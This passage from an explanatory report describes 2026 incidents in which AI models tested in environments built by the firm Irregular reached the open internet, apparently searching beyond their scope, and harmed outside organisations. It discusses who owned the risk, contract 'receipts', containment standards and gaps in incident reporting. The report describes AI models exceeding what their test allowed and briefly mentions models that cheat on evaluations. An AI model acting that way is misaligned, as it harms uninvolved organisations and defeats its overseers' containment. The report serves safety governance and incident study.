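Anthropic says that it or Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the runs as they happened or read the records more thoroughly afterwards. The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic found it only in late July. The instructions also put no limit on where the models could look for their target.

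The split resembles the one in the hospital example. Irregular built the environment and could inspect its connections, Anthropic could read its models' reasoning, and the organisations that were harmed knew nothing about the test. If one person had owned the risk of an open connection, as Feakins and his co-authors recommend, that person would have had to confirm that the connection was closed. Anthropic now says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and plans stricter checks on its suppliers.

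Contracts between developers and testers can also assign these duties. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that such contracts cover the agreed test but not the tester's infrastructure. If a tester discovers months later that it set up an environment wrongly, its customer needs to know which runs used that environment. The commentary recommends a "receipt" for every evaluation, modelled on the records software teams keep of which version ran, how it was configured and who approved it.

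Existing standards partly address this. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on dividing responsibilities with suppliers and customers, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, covers suppliers and the separation of test systems from live ones. Their main purpose is to protect an organisation's own work and data. Containing a model under test also means protecting people outside the organisation from it, which is closer to the work of a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses.

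It is unclear whether any standard sets detailed rules for containing an AI model during a test. In its account of the incidents, Anthropic does not name one that either company was meant to follow. NIST's published suggestions for evaluators on models that cheat concern whether the score is valid, not whether the test could harm outsiders.

A standard on containment might require confirmation from someone outside the test team that the environment was sealed, an automatic stop if a model reached an unapproved address, and a record linking every run to its set-up. It would also have to settle when a test may use the internet. A sealed environment is safer, but testing in one may underestimate what a model could do with a real connection. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of this choice.

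### One fault and four announcements

News of the shared fault travelled much faster between the companies than it did to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies its three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| Late July | Irregular tells the relevant developers |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
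| By 5 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 18 September | Bloomberg reports Google's incidents |

Willison (2026), a blogger who quoted OpenAI's account, had by then created a label for accidental cyberattacks "to keep track of them all". Until September, readers could easily think the announcements described separate failures. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, covers the Anthropic cases. If a database records each company's announcement separately, anyone who counts the entries will find four failures and may not see that they shared a cause.

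The published accounts still differ on how many test scenarios were involved. Anthropic describes three, whereas SC Media reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to an issue in one. A joint report could have settled this, and Irregular's other customers would have learned from it which of their own tests to examine.

Ziosi and colleagues describe wider weaknesses in incident reporting. Companies and governments have no shared definition of a reportable incident, and public databases store different information in different formats. Most reporting outside the EU is voluntary, so failures inside AI companies are under-represented. Only a small share of reported incidents lead to a visible correction, and too many minor reports could overwhelm a regulator.

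The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but those reports don't go to every company that uses the same tester. A standard could add a common form for listing the suppliers involved, the affected versions and dates, the organisations notified and the correction made. Developers could share the completed form first with the tester's other customers and anyone harmed, then publish a version without security details by a fixed date.

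Someone would also have to check that the form was accurate. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. A review of the whole fault would need records from Irregular and all four developers, and any of them could refuse unless a law or contract already required it to cooperate.
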